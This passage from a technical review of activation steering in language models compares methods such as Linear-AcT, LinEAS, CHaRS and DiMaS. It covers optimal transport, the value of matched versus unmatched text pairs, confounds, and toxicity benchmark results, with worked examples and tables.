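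Suppose one coordinate has the values 0, 2 and 1 for three source texts and 5, 3 and 7 for three target texts. Sorting gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, 5, 7. The squared Wasserstein distance is the average squared gap between partners:

(3² + 4² + 5²)/3 = 50/3, or about 16.7.

Matching the numbers in the order listed would give (5² + 1² + 6²)/3 = 62/3 instead, and listing the texts in a different order would change this figure.

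Linear-AcT then fits a line, *ωa* + *β*, that takes each sorted source value *a* as close as possible to its partner. The source average is 1 and the target average is 5, so the centred values are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The least-squares scale is the sum of their products divided by the sum of the squared source values:

*ω* = (2 + 0 + 2)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 2, and *β* = 5 − 2 × 1 = 3.

(The paper prints the target's sum of squares in the denominator. That would give a scale of 0.5, which does not minimise the error in its own definition.)

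| Sorted source value | After the mean shift, *a* + 4 | After scale and shift, 2*a* + 3 | Sorted target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Scaling the source values by 2 and then adding 3 turns them into the target values, so the distance falls to zero. Adding only the difference in means, 4, gives 4, 5 and 6, and leaves a distance of (1² + 0² + 1²)/3 = 2/3. Most of the original distance of 50/3 came from the difference in means, and the rest from the difference in spread.

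Repeating this calculation for every coordinate gives each one a scale and a shift. Together, the shifts form an ordinary steering vector, which can point in any direction. The scales are more limited because they stretch activations only along the model's own coordinates, not along combinations of them.

A strength λ between 0 and 1 controls how far each value moves. The edited value is (1 − λ)*a* + λ(*ωa* + *β*), so at λ = 0.5 the value 2 moves halfway to 7 and becomes 4.5. When removing a behaviour, Rodríguez and colleagues by default edit only values within the range seen in the source set. In the example, a value of 10 would stay at 10, because three texts with values from 0 to 2 are little evidence that 23 is the right replacement.

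How much the scale helps depends on the task. Rodríguez and colleagues compared Linear-AcT with Mean-AcT, a version with all scales set to 1. In Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, the two methods reduced toxicity about equally, from 4.17% of replies to 0.56% with Linear-AcT and 0.54% with Mean-AcT, even though toxic and non-toxic activations differ in spread. When the researchers instead made the model write about a chosen concept, Linear-AcT had its strongest effect at λ ≈ 1, as the theory predicts, while Mean-AcT needed λ ≈ 2.5.

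### Errors that pass from layer to layer

An edit in one layer changes the input to every later layer, so edits calculated separately for each layer can overshoot when applied together. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 for source texts and 5 for target texts after the first layer, and the second layer doubles it, giving averages of 2 and 10. Calculated separately, the mean shifts are 4 for the first layer and 8 for the second. When both are applied, the first shift moves the source average from 1 to 5, the second layer doubles it to 10, and the second shift raises it to 18, although the target is 10.

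Linear-AcT prevents this by fitting the layers in order. After fitting the first layer, it runs the source texts again with that edit switched on, and only then fits the second. In the example, the second shift becomes zero. But Linear-AcT never revises the first edit. If that edit leaves one value 0.5 too high and the next layer multiplies the value by 6, the error grows to 3. A slightly worse match in the first layer might have avoided this, but a method that fits each layer only once can't find it.

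### LinEAS, step by step

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), by largely the same team, fits all the edits together. The frozen network is a chain of functions *f*₁, *f*₂, …, and LinEAS inserts an edit *T*ₗ after each of the *L* layers it targets:

*f*₁ → *T*₁ → *f*₂ → *T*₂ → … → *f*ₗ → *T*ₗ → … → *f*ₗ₊₁ (with *l* = *L* at the end).

Each edit has the same form as in Linear-AcT, *T*ₗ(*x*) = ωₗ ⊙ *x* + *b*ₗ, where ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the edit has 8,192 numbers to learn, about a quarter as many as a rank-4 LoReFT edit.

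Training repeats the following steps.

1. The target texts run through the unedited network, and a program stores their activations at every targeted layer. This has to happen only once, because the edits never touch these runs.
2. A batch of source texts runs through the network with all the current edits switched on.
3. For every coordinate of every targeted layer, the program sorts the source values and the target values across texts and computes the squared Wasserstein distance between them. The loss is the sum of all these distances.
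4. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how a loss depends on each parameter, passes back through the frozen layers to all the scales and shifts. A gradient step then changes them to reduce the loss.
5. If the developer wants a sparse edit, a final step pulls small changes to zero.

The early paper by Rodríguez and colleagues describes sorting along the feature axis, which would mix up different coordinates of the same text. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* corrects this by sorting each coordinate across texts.

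Because the loss includes every layer, the gradient for *T*₁ reflects the mismatch it causes in later layers. In the example above, the squared error is 0.25 in the first layer and 9 in the second. The larger error strongly pushes training to adjust the first edit, even if the first layer then matches somewhat less well. The early paper says that layer-by-layer fitting "is to blame for poor generalization", while the thesis presents this as a hypothesis.

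#### Why the distances are one-dimensional

The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance compares each coordinate separately, so it cannot account for how coordinates vary together. For example, if the source activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the target activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0), each coordinate has the values 0 and 1 in both sets, so the summed distance is zero even though the sets share no activations. A full Wasserstein distance would detect the difference because it couples whole activations.

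LinEAS uses a sum of one-dimensional distances despite this limitation because it usually has far fewer texts than dimensions. With 32 texts per set and thousands of coordinates, the points are so sparse that the best coupling between them gives little information about the distributions they come from. But 32 sorted values give a usable estimate of the distribution of a single coordinate. In LinEAS's experiments, the sum also gave more robust estimates and better task results than Sinkhorn divergences, a standard multivariate alternative.

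#### Editing fewer activations

The sparsity penalty has two parts. The first adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, |ω − 1| for the scales and |*b*| for the shifts. The second treats the changes in each layer as vectors and adds up their lengths, weighting each layer by the square root of its number of coordinates. A constant γ sets the penalty's weight relative to the Wasserstein loss.

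The first part applies soft-thresholding after each gradient step. With a threshold of 0.1, a shift of 0.05 becomes 0 and a shift of 0.3 becomes 0.2. A scale of 1.04 returns to exactly 1 because it differs from 1 by less than the threshold. The second part shrinks all of a layer's scale changes, or all of its shifts, by a common factor, and sets them all to zero if their combined length is small enough. The first part therefore selects which coordinates to edit, and the second selects which layers. Fitting each layer separately gives no comparable way to choose between an edit in layer 5 and one in layer 20.

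Soft-thresholding also weakens the changes that survive, as in the drop from 0.3 to 0.2. Rodríguez and colleagues tried retraining the surviving parameters without the penalty but saw no improvement. On Qwen2.5-7B, a sparse edit could reduce toxicity about as much as a full one while leaving about 99% of the activations unchanged.

#### Deciding how strongly to edit each input

LinEAS applies its maps to every input, including text that is already harmless. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a small classifier to each layer that sets the edit strength for each activation, and trains it together with the maps. The Wasserstein loss alone did not favour low strengths, so the classifiers learned values close to 1 everywhere, which is ordinary LinEAS. The method therefore needs a second loss that penalises differences between a text's edited and unedited activations. The model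 produces both, so these pairs require no extra data collection.

### Transport that bends

The maps so far are all affine, so they can shift and stretch a set of activations but not split or bend it. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, or CHaRS, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that an affine map is too simple for a concept that takes several forms. Toxic text, for instance, includes threats and obscenities. CHaRS works in four steps.

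1. It divides each set of activations into clusters.
2. It computes a coupling between the source clusters and the target clusters. The coupling may divide one source cluster among several target clusters.
3. It gives each source cluster a shift, from the cluster's centre to the average of the target centres coupled with it.
4. It moves a new activation by a weighted mixture of these shifts, with more weight on nearby clusters.

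With only one cluster per set, this is the difference in means. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) shows that it can also come close to the difference in means with many clusters, because the shifts, weighted by the sizes of the source clusters, average to that difference whatever the coupling. Suppose two equal source clusters have their centres at 0 and 10, and two equal target clusters have theirs at 2 and 14. The overall means are 5 and 8, so the difference in means is 3. Coupling 0 with 2 and 10 with 14 gives shifts of 2 and 4, which average 3. Coupling 0 with 14 and 10 with 2 gives shifts of 14 and −8, which also average 3. The coupling therefore matters only if different activations get noticeably different mixtures of the shifts.

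At its default settings, CHaRS was statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight of Makarov's tests, which measured toxicity and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) on two models at two strengths. Makarov then built a variant that fits individual tokens instead of text averages, uses 32 clusters and gives nearly all the weight to the closest ones. At a high strength, this variant left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference in means on Gemma-2 2B and 51–61% less on Granite-3.1 2B. A second variant, whose shift was nearly the same for every token, also left 14–30% less, so some of the gain may come from a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently. The results also depend partly on which classifier measures toxicity. The gain held with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma.

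Another approach couples individual activations instead of clusters. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) observe that activations at a given layer have nearly the same length, typically varying by 2.5–7.3% in the four models they studied. So they treat the activations as points on a sphere and change only their direction. Their coupling comes from a Schrödinger bridge, the random process closest to undirected diffusion that still turns one distribution into the other. The method moves a new activation towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, with weights that depend on distance and the coupling. If a prompt looks unlike the training examples, the method weakens the edit or skips it. Dalili and colleagues report better results than earlier steering methods in nearly all their tests of helpfulness,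 truthfulness and toxicity, with little loss on unrelated tasks.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) derives an input-dependent edit from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two activations. With the simplest kernel, the edit is the difference in means. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) trains a velocity field that carries activations along curved paths from long-winded reasoning to concise reasoning. Such a field can in theory turn any distribution into any other, but the learned field can be very weak in the region between the two sets, so activations may move too slowly there.

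### Robot policies

The clearest case for non-linear maps comes from robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how fast a robot running such a model moves, or how high it lifts its gripper, without changing the task. They recorded activations during simulated runs and computed the speed of each movement. Activations from the slowest movements formed one set, and those from the fastest formed the other. Which set served as the source depended on whether the robot should speed up or slow down.

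DiMaS couples whole activations across the two sets. For a new activation, it finds the nearest one in the source set, looks up where the coupling maps that source activation, and moves the new activation halfway there by default. A linear classifier determines whether to edit, so a robot that already moves slowly enough, for example, is left unchanged.

Khayatan and colleagues tested DiMaS on two models, SmolVLA and π₀.₅. It changed the speed in both directions on both models, and the height on π₀.₅, though changing the height caused more failures. A robot that keeps its gripper low cannot lift an object into a basket. On a set of longer tasks, slowing the robot down reduced the success rate from 96% to 90%. Linear edits were unreliable, and those for "faster" and "slower" often changed the speed in the same direction.

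A linear classifier nevertheless separated fast from slow activations with nearly 100% accuracy in the part of SmolVLA that generates movements. But when the researchers moved the fast activations along the classifier's direction, their distribution still had the wrong shape and did not cover the slow ones. ITI's classifier direction had a similar weakness in language models. The comparison between DiMaS and difference in means is less clear, because difference in means was applied to the part of the model that processes images and language, while DiMaS was applied to the part that generates movements. The comparison with the other linear method, which is based on regression, does not have this problem because the researchers tried that method in both parts.

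Linear edits are still used for robots too. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains an ITI-style classifier on activations from successful and failed runs, then uses the classifier's weights as a steering vector. The goal is to help the robot models π₀.₅ and Cosmos Policy succeed more often in unfamiliar situations.

### Labels for sets instead of items

All these methods still need a label that assigns each example to one of the two sets. If the two labels are swapped, the same algorithm learns the opposite edit. LinEAS maps can also be inverted. In the one-coordinate example, the inverse of 2*a* + 3 is (*a* − 3)/2. In experiments with an image generator, inverting maps that removed a concept from pictures tended to add that concept.

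The labels come from different sources. For toxicity, the LinEAS experiments took them from a public collection of toxic and non-toxic comments. *RoboIRS* labels each run by its outcome, and DiMaS uses a measurement that a program computes from the robot's movements. DiMaS also discards movements in the middle of the speed range, because they would blur the difference between the sets.

Some experiments with these methods use matched texts anyway. To teach an image generator a style such as watercolour, the Linear-AcT team used 2,048 captions as the source set and the same captions with added style tags as the target set. The method then sorts each coordinate separately, which discards the information about which captions match. "Unpaired" therefore means only that the algorithm doesn't require matched examples.

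## What does a pair reveal that two unpaired sets cannot?

A matched pair is a source item and its true counterpart, such as a blunt email and the same email rewritten politely. It is a contrast pair rather than a counterfactual input pair because it needs no expected output after a swap. What a developer loses without such pairs depends on the purpose of the edit.

### Several maps can fit the same two sets

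Suppose one coordinate of the activation has the values −1, 0 and 1 for three blunt emails and 4, 5 and 6 for three polite ones. The map *x* → 5 + *x* turns the first set into the second. So does *x* → 5 − *x*, which sends −1 to 6 and 1 to 4. Both maps produce the same set, so comparing sets cannot show which map is right.

Optimal transport picks the map with the least average squared movement. The first map moves every value by 5, so its average squared movement is 25. The second moves the values by 7, 5 and 3, which gives 83/3, or about 27.7, so optimal transport picks the first. If the second map is the true one, the chosen map's values for the individual emails are off by 2, 0 and 2. The mean squared error is then (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3, even though the distance between the edited set and the target set is zero. The distance that LinEAS minimises is also zero for both maps. Only its optional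 sparsity penalty, which grows with |ω − 1|, favours the first.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, describe the general problem that some functions move the items of a distribution but leave the distribution unchanged. The reflection *x* → 2μ − *x* does this to a bell curve with mean μ. Applying the reflection and then the correct map gives another map that fits the target set perfectly. Under mild conditions every continuous distribution has such functions, so more unpaired data does not help. In one of their experiments, the correct map rotates handwritten digits by 90 degrees. Methods that only matched the set of upright digits to the set of rotated ones often turned a digit into a different digit.

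### When least movement is a reasonable assumption

Causal inference has the same difficulty, because nobody observes one patient both with and without a treatment. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives an example in which an outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under one condition and between 1 and 2 under another. If an item has the value 0.8 under the first condition, its value under the second would be 1.8 if the second condition adds 1 to every value, or 1.2 if it turns each value *x* into 2 − *x*. Both mechanisms produce the same two distributions.

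The first mechanism preserves ranks: an item that exceeds 80% of the others still does so afterwards. In one dimension, only one map between two continuous distributions preserves ranks, and it is the one that optimal transport finds. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result to many dimensions, where there is no simple ranking. They require instead that the difference between two items never points backwards after the change, in the sense that

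(*T*(*x*₁) − *T*(*x*₂)) · (*x*₁ − *x*₂) ≥ 0.

Another test of the approach used ellipses, where the model sees one point and has to infer the rest of the curve. The average error was 0.76% with optimal-transport couplings and 2.30% for the same kind of model without them, so the couplings helped but did not account for most of the accuracy.

The proof depends on this assumption, which the data cannot confirm. The corresponding assumption in epidemiology rules out "defiers", people whom a risk factor would protect, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write that its plausibility depends on the context. It seems plausible for politeness, because although polite rewriting lengthens most emails, the longest blunt email probably still becomes the longest polite one.

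Optimal transport fails for edits that reverse something. For example, the source set might be film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and the target set the same reviews with every verdict reversed. Both sets contain the same mixture of verdicts, so the least movement between them is none, and optimal transport leaves the reviews as they are. A few reviews matched with their reversed versions would reveal the reversal.

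A second weakness is that optimal transport measures movement over the whole activation, which includes topic as well as tone. It may well couple a blunt email about a refund with a polite one about a refund. But if the polite set contains no emails about refunds, it has to couple the blunt email with a polite one about another topic.

### One pair may be enough

In the example with three emails, pairing −1 with 6 rules out 5 + *x*. Pairing 0 with 5 doesn't distinguish 5 + *x* from 5 − *x*, because both maps send 0 to 5. Even an informative pair doesn't determine the map without a further assumption. Three source values and three target values allow six one-to-one couplings, and the pair (−1, 6) leaves two of them. Assuming that the map is a straight line leaves only 5 − *x*.

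Shrestha and colleagues replace the straight line with a sparsity condition. Roughly, each input coordinate may influence only some output coordinates, in a pattern that distinguishes its influence from that of every other input coordinate. They prove that under this and some technical conditions, the two distributions and a single randomly drawn pair determine the correct map with probability one. On two-dimensional synthetic data, adding one pair cut the average error from 0.83 to 0.17.

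For the rotated digits, one pair gave an error of 0.20. A method that used digit labels but no pairs had an error of 0.35, and methods with neither pairs nor labels had errors between 0.60 and 0.81. Turning line drawings of shoes into rotated photographs took ten pairs. The researchers attribute this to imperfect optimisation and to real images meeting the conditions only approximately. They did not test language-model activations, where a change of tone may well affect many coordinates at once. Still, the result suggests that a developer with two large collections might do better to write ten matched examples than to collect another thousand unmatched ones.

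### The same average with less noise

None of this affects a steering vector made by averaging, such as CAA's, which stays the same when someone shuffles the pairs. Matched texts nevertheless give a more accurate vector, because the two members of a pair share their content. For *n* source activations *x* and their counterparts *y*, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) − 2 Cov(*x*, *y*)]/*n*,

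and for independently collected texts the covariance is zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives the same saving, 2 Cov/*n*, for comparing two language models on the same questions. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 in both sets, the correlation within pairs is 0.9, and there are 32 texts per set.

- With matched texts, the variance is (1 + 1 − 1.8)/32 = 0.00625, and the standard error is 0.08.
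- With independent texts, the variance is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the standard error is 0.25.

It would take 320 independent texts per set to match the accuracy of the 32 pairs.

Errors of this size can add up to a large error over thousands of coordinates. If 4,096 coordinates all have errors like this one's, the expected squared length of the total error is 4,096 × 0.0625 = 256 for independent texts and 25.6 for matched ones. If the true shift has length 10, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true shifts would be about 0.53 without matching and 0.89 with it.

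A correlation of 0.9 is optimistic for many kinds of text. It is most likely for pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) produces by putting 100 machine-generated subjects into a template. A freely rewritten email shares less with the original. The gain from pairing also varies in tests of how well image models handle altered pictures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), pairing each altered picture with its original reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured pictures.

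The gain in precision comes from having both versions of each text in the data. If a developer collects 32 pairs and then loses the record of which text matches which, the vector's standard error is still 0.08, but the developer would estimate it as 0.25 from the two sets alone.

The record also shows whether the differences within pairs point in similar directions. In the earlier example of averaging, the polite activations were (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the blunt ones were (1, 2) and (−2, 1). The true pairs differ by (2, −1) and (2, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.12. Swapping the blunt texts between the pairs gives differences of (5, 0) and (−1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.45. The average difference is (2, 1) in both cases.

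Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that greater agreement among the activation differences from individual pairs predicts more effective steering. Low agreement suggests that no single direction represents the behaviour, which the averages of two unpaired sets cannot show. A developer with pairs can therefore check for signs that steering may work poorly before running the edited model. They also found that how well the positive and negative activations separate predicts effectiveness, and measuring this doesn't require pairs.

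### Unintended differences between the sets

A larger sample reduces random error but not a systematic difference between the sets. Let *t* be the effect of politeness on the average activation and *u* the difference between office texts and other texts. If a share *p* of the polite texts and a share *q* of the blunt texts come from offices, and the two effects simply add, the difference in means is

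*t* + (*p* − *q*)*u*.

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the vector is *t* + 0.8*u*, so adding it to an activation makes the reply sound more like office email as well as more polite. Even a million texts per set would only bring the estimate closer to this wrong vector. In matched pairs, both texts have the same topic, so *p* equals *q* and the second term is zero.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the damage by deliberately introducing a topic difference. They took ten concepts from AxBench, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and about 90% of the other came from a single topic. They computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the concept's own average.

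| Training data and vector | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Natural mix of topics, plain vector | 0.565 |
| One dominant topic, plain vector | 0.306 |
| One dominant topic, known topic direction removed | 0.583 |

The vector from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it pointed mostly towards the topic. Removing that direction reversed the whole loss, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. A skew of 90% is severe, but collections from two unrelated sources, such as film scripts and office email, may overlap even less in topic.

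Style edits can fail in the same way. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), steering a diffusion language model towards formality made it repeat "president of the Senate" instead of writing formal reviews. The features it had learned as "formal" partly reflected the vocabulary of a subject that people write about formally.

Unwanted differences can also come from the answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one statement follows from another. If most failures belong to one class, the vector largely encodes a preference for one answer and has little to do with reasoning.

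High accuracy at separating the two sets doesn't mean that a classifier has learned the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that classifiers can be very accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, if all the polite texts are office emails and none of the impolite ones are, a classifier that only detects office emails scores 100%.

### Remedies that fall short of pairing

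The simplest remedy is to label the confounding variable, here topic, and compare only texts with the same label. Subtracting blunt office texts from polite office texts gives *t*, and so does the same subtraction for film dialogue. A developer can average the two results. Labeling a text's topic is much less work than rewriting the text, but someone has to think of the confounder first, and both tones must occur in each topic.

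Another approach removes directions that should be unrelated to the concept. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues did this after finding that confounds influenced their emotion vectors. They collected activations on emotionally neutral texts and computed the principal components, the directions in which these activations vary most. They then removed the top components, enough to explain 50% of the variance, from every emotion vector. If these components are the columns of a matrix *U*, the cleaned vector is *v* − *UU*ᵀ*v*. This could also remove directions that matter for emotion, because neutral texts may vary along them too. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which uses 12,810 neutral examples for the same purpose, therefore compares the cleaned vectors with the raw ones to check whether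 cleaning helps.

Xenos and colleagues use sets of texts about other concepts instead of neutral ones. For each set *c* they compute a scatter matrix *S*ᶜ, which records how far its activations spread in every direction from the common centre of all the sets. They then form

*A* = *S*ᵗ − *r* × (the average *S*ᶜ of the other sets),

where *t* marks the target concept and *r* is a constant. The leading eigenvectors of *A* are directions in which the target set spreads widely and the others do not. Projecting the steering vector onto these directions raised the score on the skewed data from 0.306 to 0.543 and lowered the cosine similarity with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071, without any topic labels. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit in a separate test. But the method recognises a nuisance by its spread in the other sets. If every polite text ends with an email signature and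 no other text has one, the signature looks like part of politeness and survives the projection.

Researchers can also construct pairs afterwards from two unpaired sets. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each token's activation in the positive set with its nearest neighbour in the negative set, measured by cosine distance. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a few recurring components, on the differences. Using unsafe and safe replies, they found components related to refusing requests inside the "unsafe" vector, and removing them changed the model's behaviour. One negative activation can serve several positive ones, so the average of these differences need not equal the difference in means. The nearest neighbour is also only a guess at the true counterpart. If the blunt set contains no office email,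 even the closest match for a polite office email has a different topic.

Real pairs can also differ in more than the intended concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction built from prompts such as one about a young woman and one about an old man. Moving along it also changed gender. The remedy was to ask a language model for balanced pairs. Length is harder to remove, since "I think you might be mistaken" is twice as long as "You are wrong", and some of the extra words are what make it polite. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes checking whether the activation differences within pairs correlate with differences in length, sentiment or topic. If they do, the supposed concept direction partly encodes those properties. The check needs a difference for each item, so it works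 only with pairs.

### Which goals depend on the matching

Translation requires matching each sentence to its own translation. Shuffling the German sentences in a parallel English-German collection leaves both sets unchanged but pairs almost every English sentence with the wrong translation. A method that compares only the two sets cannot detect the change.

The same holds for finding where a network stores a causal variable. In DAS, the expected answer after a swap depends on which base and source are paired. Exchanging the labels 20 and 10 between the two sources used earlier with the base "4+2+8=" would leave the set of expected answers unchanged but make both examples wrong.

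Lowering toxicity is different because people judge success by the share of toxic replies. Both maps in the opening example produce the values 4, 5 and 6, so the same share of edited values lies above any threshold. Often the distribution doesn't even need to match exactly. For example, adding a constant vector reduced toxicity about as much as Linear-AcT did on Gemma-2 2B. The edited model should still answer the question, but a small shift that is the same for every input usually leaves most of the content unchanged, so the least-movement assumption is easy to defend here.

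*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* argues that the choice of correspondence already encodes the task. Retrieving images by description calls for pairs of images and captions, while learning Van Gogh's style calls for pairs that show the same scene with and without that style. The paper adds that weaker forms of correspondence need stronger assumptions about geometry. For style, pairing scenes seems useful but not necessary, since the change in brushwork is much the same for every picture. Two unmatched collections can teach the style if they show similar scenes. If the paintings are mostly of wheat fields and the photographs mostly of streets, the learned edit will add wheat as well as brushwork.

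## How do the methods compare in performance and cost?

Two of the main comparisons rank the methods very differently. In the LinEAS toxicity experiment, ReFT barely reduced toxicity and made the model worse at other things. On the AxBench steering benchmark, LoReFT scored higher than every other edit tested, and difference in means scored far lower. Much of the disagreement comes from the data each team gave the methods.

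### Reducing toxicity with 64 sentences

Rodríguez and colleagues gave every method 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, none of the latter a rewrite of a toxic one. They had the edited models continue 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and answer the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a much harder set, and used a classifier to count the toxic outputs. They measured utility by perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences (lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU.

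The team later revised some of the results. The table gives the revised figures for Qwen2.5-7B, the most capable of the three models in that version.

| Edit | Toxic replies, RTP (%) | Toxic replies, TET (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 25.16 | 10.67 | 74.26 |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 6.80 | 21.22 | 10.65 | 74.23 |
| CAA, all layers | 1.20 | 9.25 | 12.83 | 48.58 |
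| ReFT | 3.33 | 20.38 | 13.80 | 70.43 |
| ITI | 2.63 | 19.98 | 9.63 | 74.08 |
| Linear-AcT | 2.72 | 21.64 | 11.42 | 72.18 |
| LinEAS | 1.95 | 14.95 | 10.91 | 73.67 |
| LoFIT-RL (oracle) | 1.10 | 7.11 | 10.91 | 73.87 |

LoFIT-RL is an oracle because it trains on scores from the same classifier that grades the test. The model writes a reply, the classifier scores it, and reinforcement learning makes replies with good scores more probable. Ordinary developers don't have this advantage, so the row roughly indicates how well an edit could perform.

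LinEAS halved toxicity on RTP and cut it by two-fifths on TET, while MMLU fell by about half a point. It reduced toxicity even more on Gemma-2 2B, from 4.00% to 0.73% on RTP and from 13.39% to 4.02% on TET. The abstract of *LinEAS* describes the method as "becoming competitive with oracle-dependent methods". That is fair for utility, but it overstates the toxicity results, since on Qwen2.5-7B the oracle-dependent method left about half as many toxic replies as LinEAS did.

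Some of the smaller gaps in the table mean little. On RTP, LinEAS left about 20 toxic replies in 1,000 (1.95%) and ITI about 26 (2.63%), and both percentages varied by almost half a point between repetitions. LinEAS's lead over ITI is therefore uncertain on RTP, though it is clear on TET. Its lead over Linear-AcT on TET differs between versions of the results. In the earlier version, Linear-AcT left 16.04% toxic replies and LinEAS 15.39%, a gap of less than one point. In the revised version the gap is almost seven points, mainly because Linear-AcT's figure rose to 21.64%. If repeating an experiment can change a baseline that much, the revised gap is not a reliable estimate of LinEAS's advantage.

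### Why CAA and ReFT did badly

The LinEAS paper notes that CAA and ReFT are designed for paired data and that neither ran in its intended setting. But the two methods failed in different ways, and the lack of paired data only partly explains their failures.

CAA lowered toxicity more than any other edit except the oracle, but it badly degraded the model. On Gemma-2 2B, MMLU accuracy fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On DeepSeek-7B, a fourth model in the earlier version, perplexity rose above 1,000. As Rodríguez and colleagues remark, random sentences are not toxic, so a low toxicity score from such a model does not show that the edit worked.

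Unmatched texts make CAA's averages noisier, and the results with 1,024 sentences per set suggest that this noise caused much of the drop in its MMLU score. With that much data, CAA on Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.6% on MMLU, up from 48.6% with fewer sentences, and toxicity stayed low, at 2.00% on RTP and 11.24% on TET. Matched pairs would probably also have helped by reducing the noise.

The number of edited layers also mattered. The CAA row comes from adding a vector at every layer, whereas the original method edits one. Shifts computed separately for each layer can overshoot when they act together. When the team edited only the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, at the same strength of 1, MMLU stayed at 73.5%, but the model produced about as many toxic replies on RTP as before. A weaker vector at several layers, or a stronger one at the middle layer, might have given a better compromise.

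ReFT's result is harder to interpret, because its loss requires prompts with target answers and the data contained neither. Rodríguez and colleagues report training ReFT for ten passes over the data, a number they chose by trying several, but they do not state which text served as the prompt and which as the target. The instructions published with the *LinEAS* code cover LinEAS's own toxicity run but not a ReFT baseline.

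The team may have trained the edit on the non-toxic sentences alone, or it may have used each toxic sentence as a prompt and an unrelated non-toxic one as the target, which trains the model to change the subject. Both tests require an acceptable continuation of a provocative opening, and neither training setup includes examples of one.

Giving ReFT more of the wrong kind of text, 1,024 sentences per set, did not make up for the missing targets. Its toxicity on RTP was within 0.6 percentage points of the unedited model's for all four models, whereas the larger sets should have helped if ReFT had only lacked examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy fell further, from 70.4% to 60.4%, with large differences between runs.

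Having only 32 sentences to train an edit through the model's output doesn't seem to be the problem either. The oracle also trains through the output and started from the same sentences, but it had a toxicity signal for every reply the model wrote.

The experiment is a good reason to choose LinEAS over ReFT for someone who has two small, unmatched collections of text and does not want to write more. It does not show how ReFT would perform with 32 toxic openings and an acceptable continuation for each, which would be the natural comparison.

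### From one sentence to a thousand

On Qwen2.5-7B, the team also varied the number of sentences per set from 1 to 1,024. LinEAS was effective with very few sentences and gave stable results from 32 upwards. The oracle diverged above 128 sentences. This may be because the team kept its training settings fixed, as the oracle is sensitive to them.

The methods that fit each layer separately gained more from extra data. The next table gives the percentage of toxic replies on TET, from the earlier version of the results. In each cell, the first figure is for 32 sentences per set and the second is for 1,024.

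| Model | No edit | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.4 | 7.2 → 2.7 | 7.8 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 15.2 → 10.7 | 11.1 → 9.4 | 12.1 → 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 → 15.5 | 13.9 → 11.6 | 12.7 → 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2 | 20.7 → 18.2 | 16.0 → 13.6 | 15.4 → 13.9 |

LinEAS's advantage is mainly in small samples. With 1,024 sentences, Linear-AcT had slightly better TET results than LinEAS on three of the four models, and ITI did best on Gemma-2 2B, where it also had the better perplexity and MMLU accuracy. These results from Rodríguez and colleagues contradict their claim that LinEAS beats all other methods by a large margin at that sample size.

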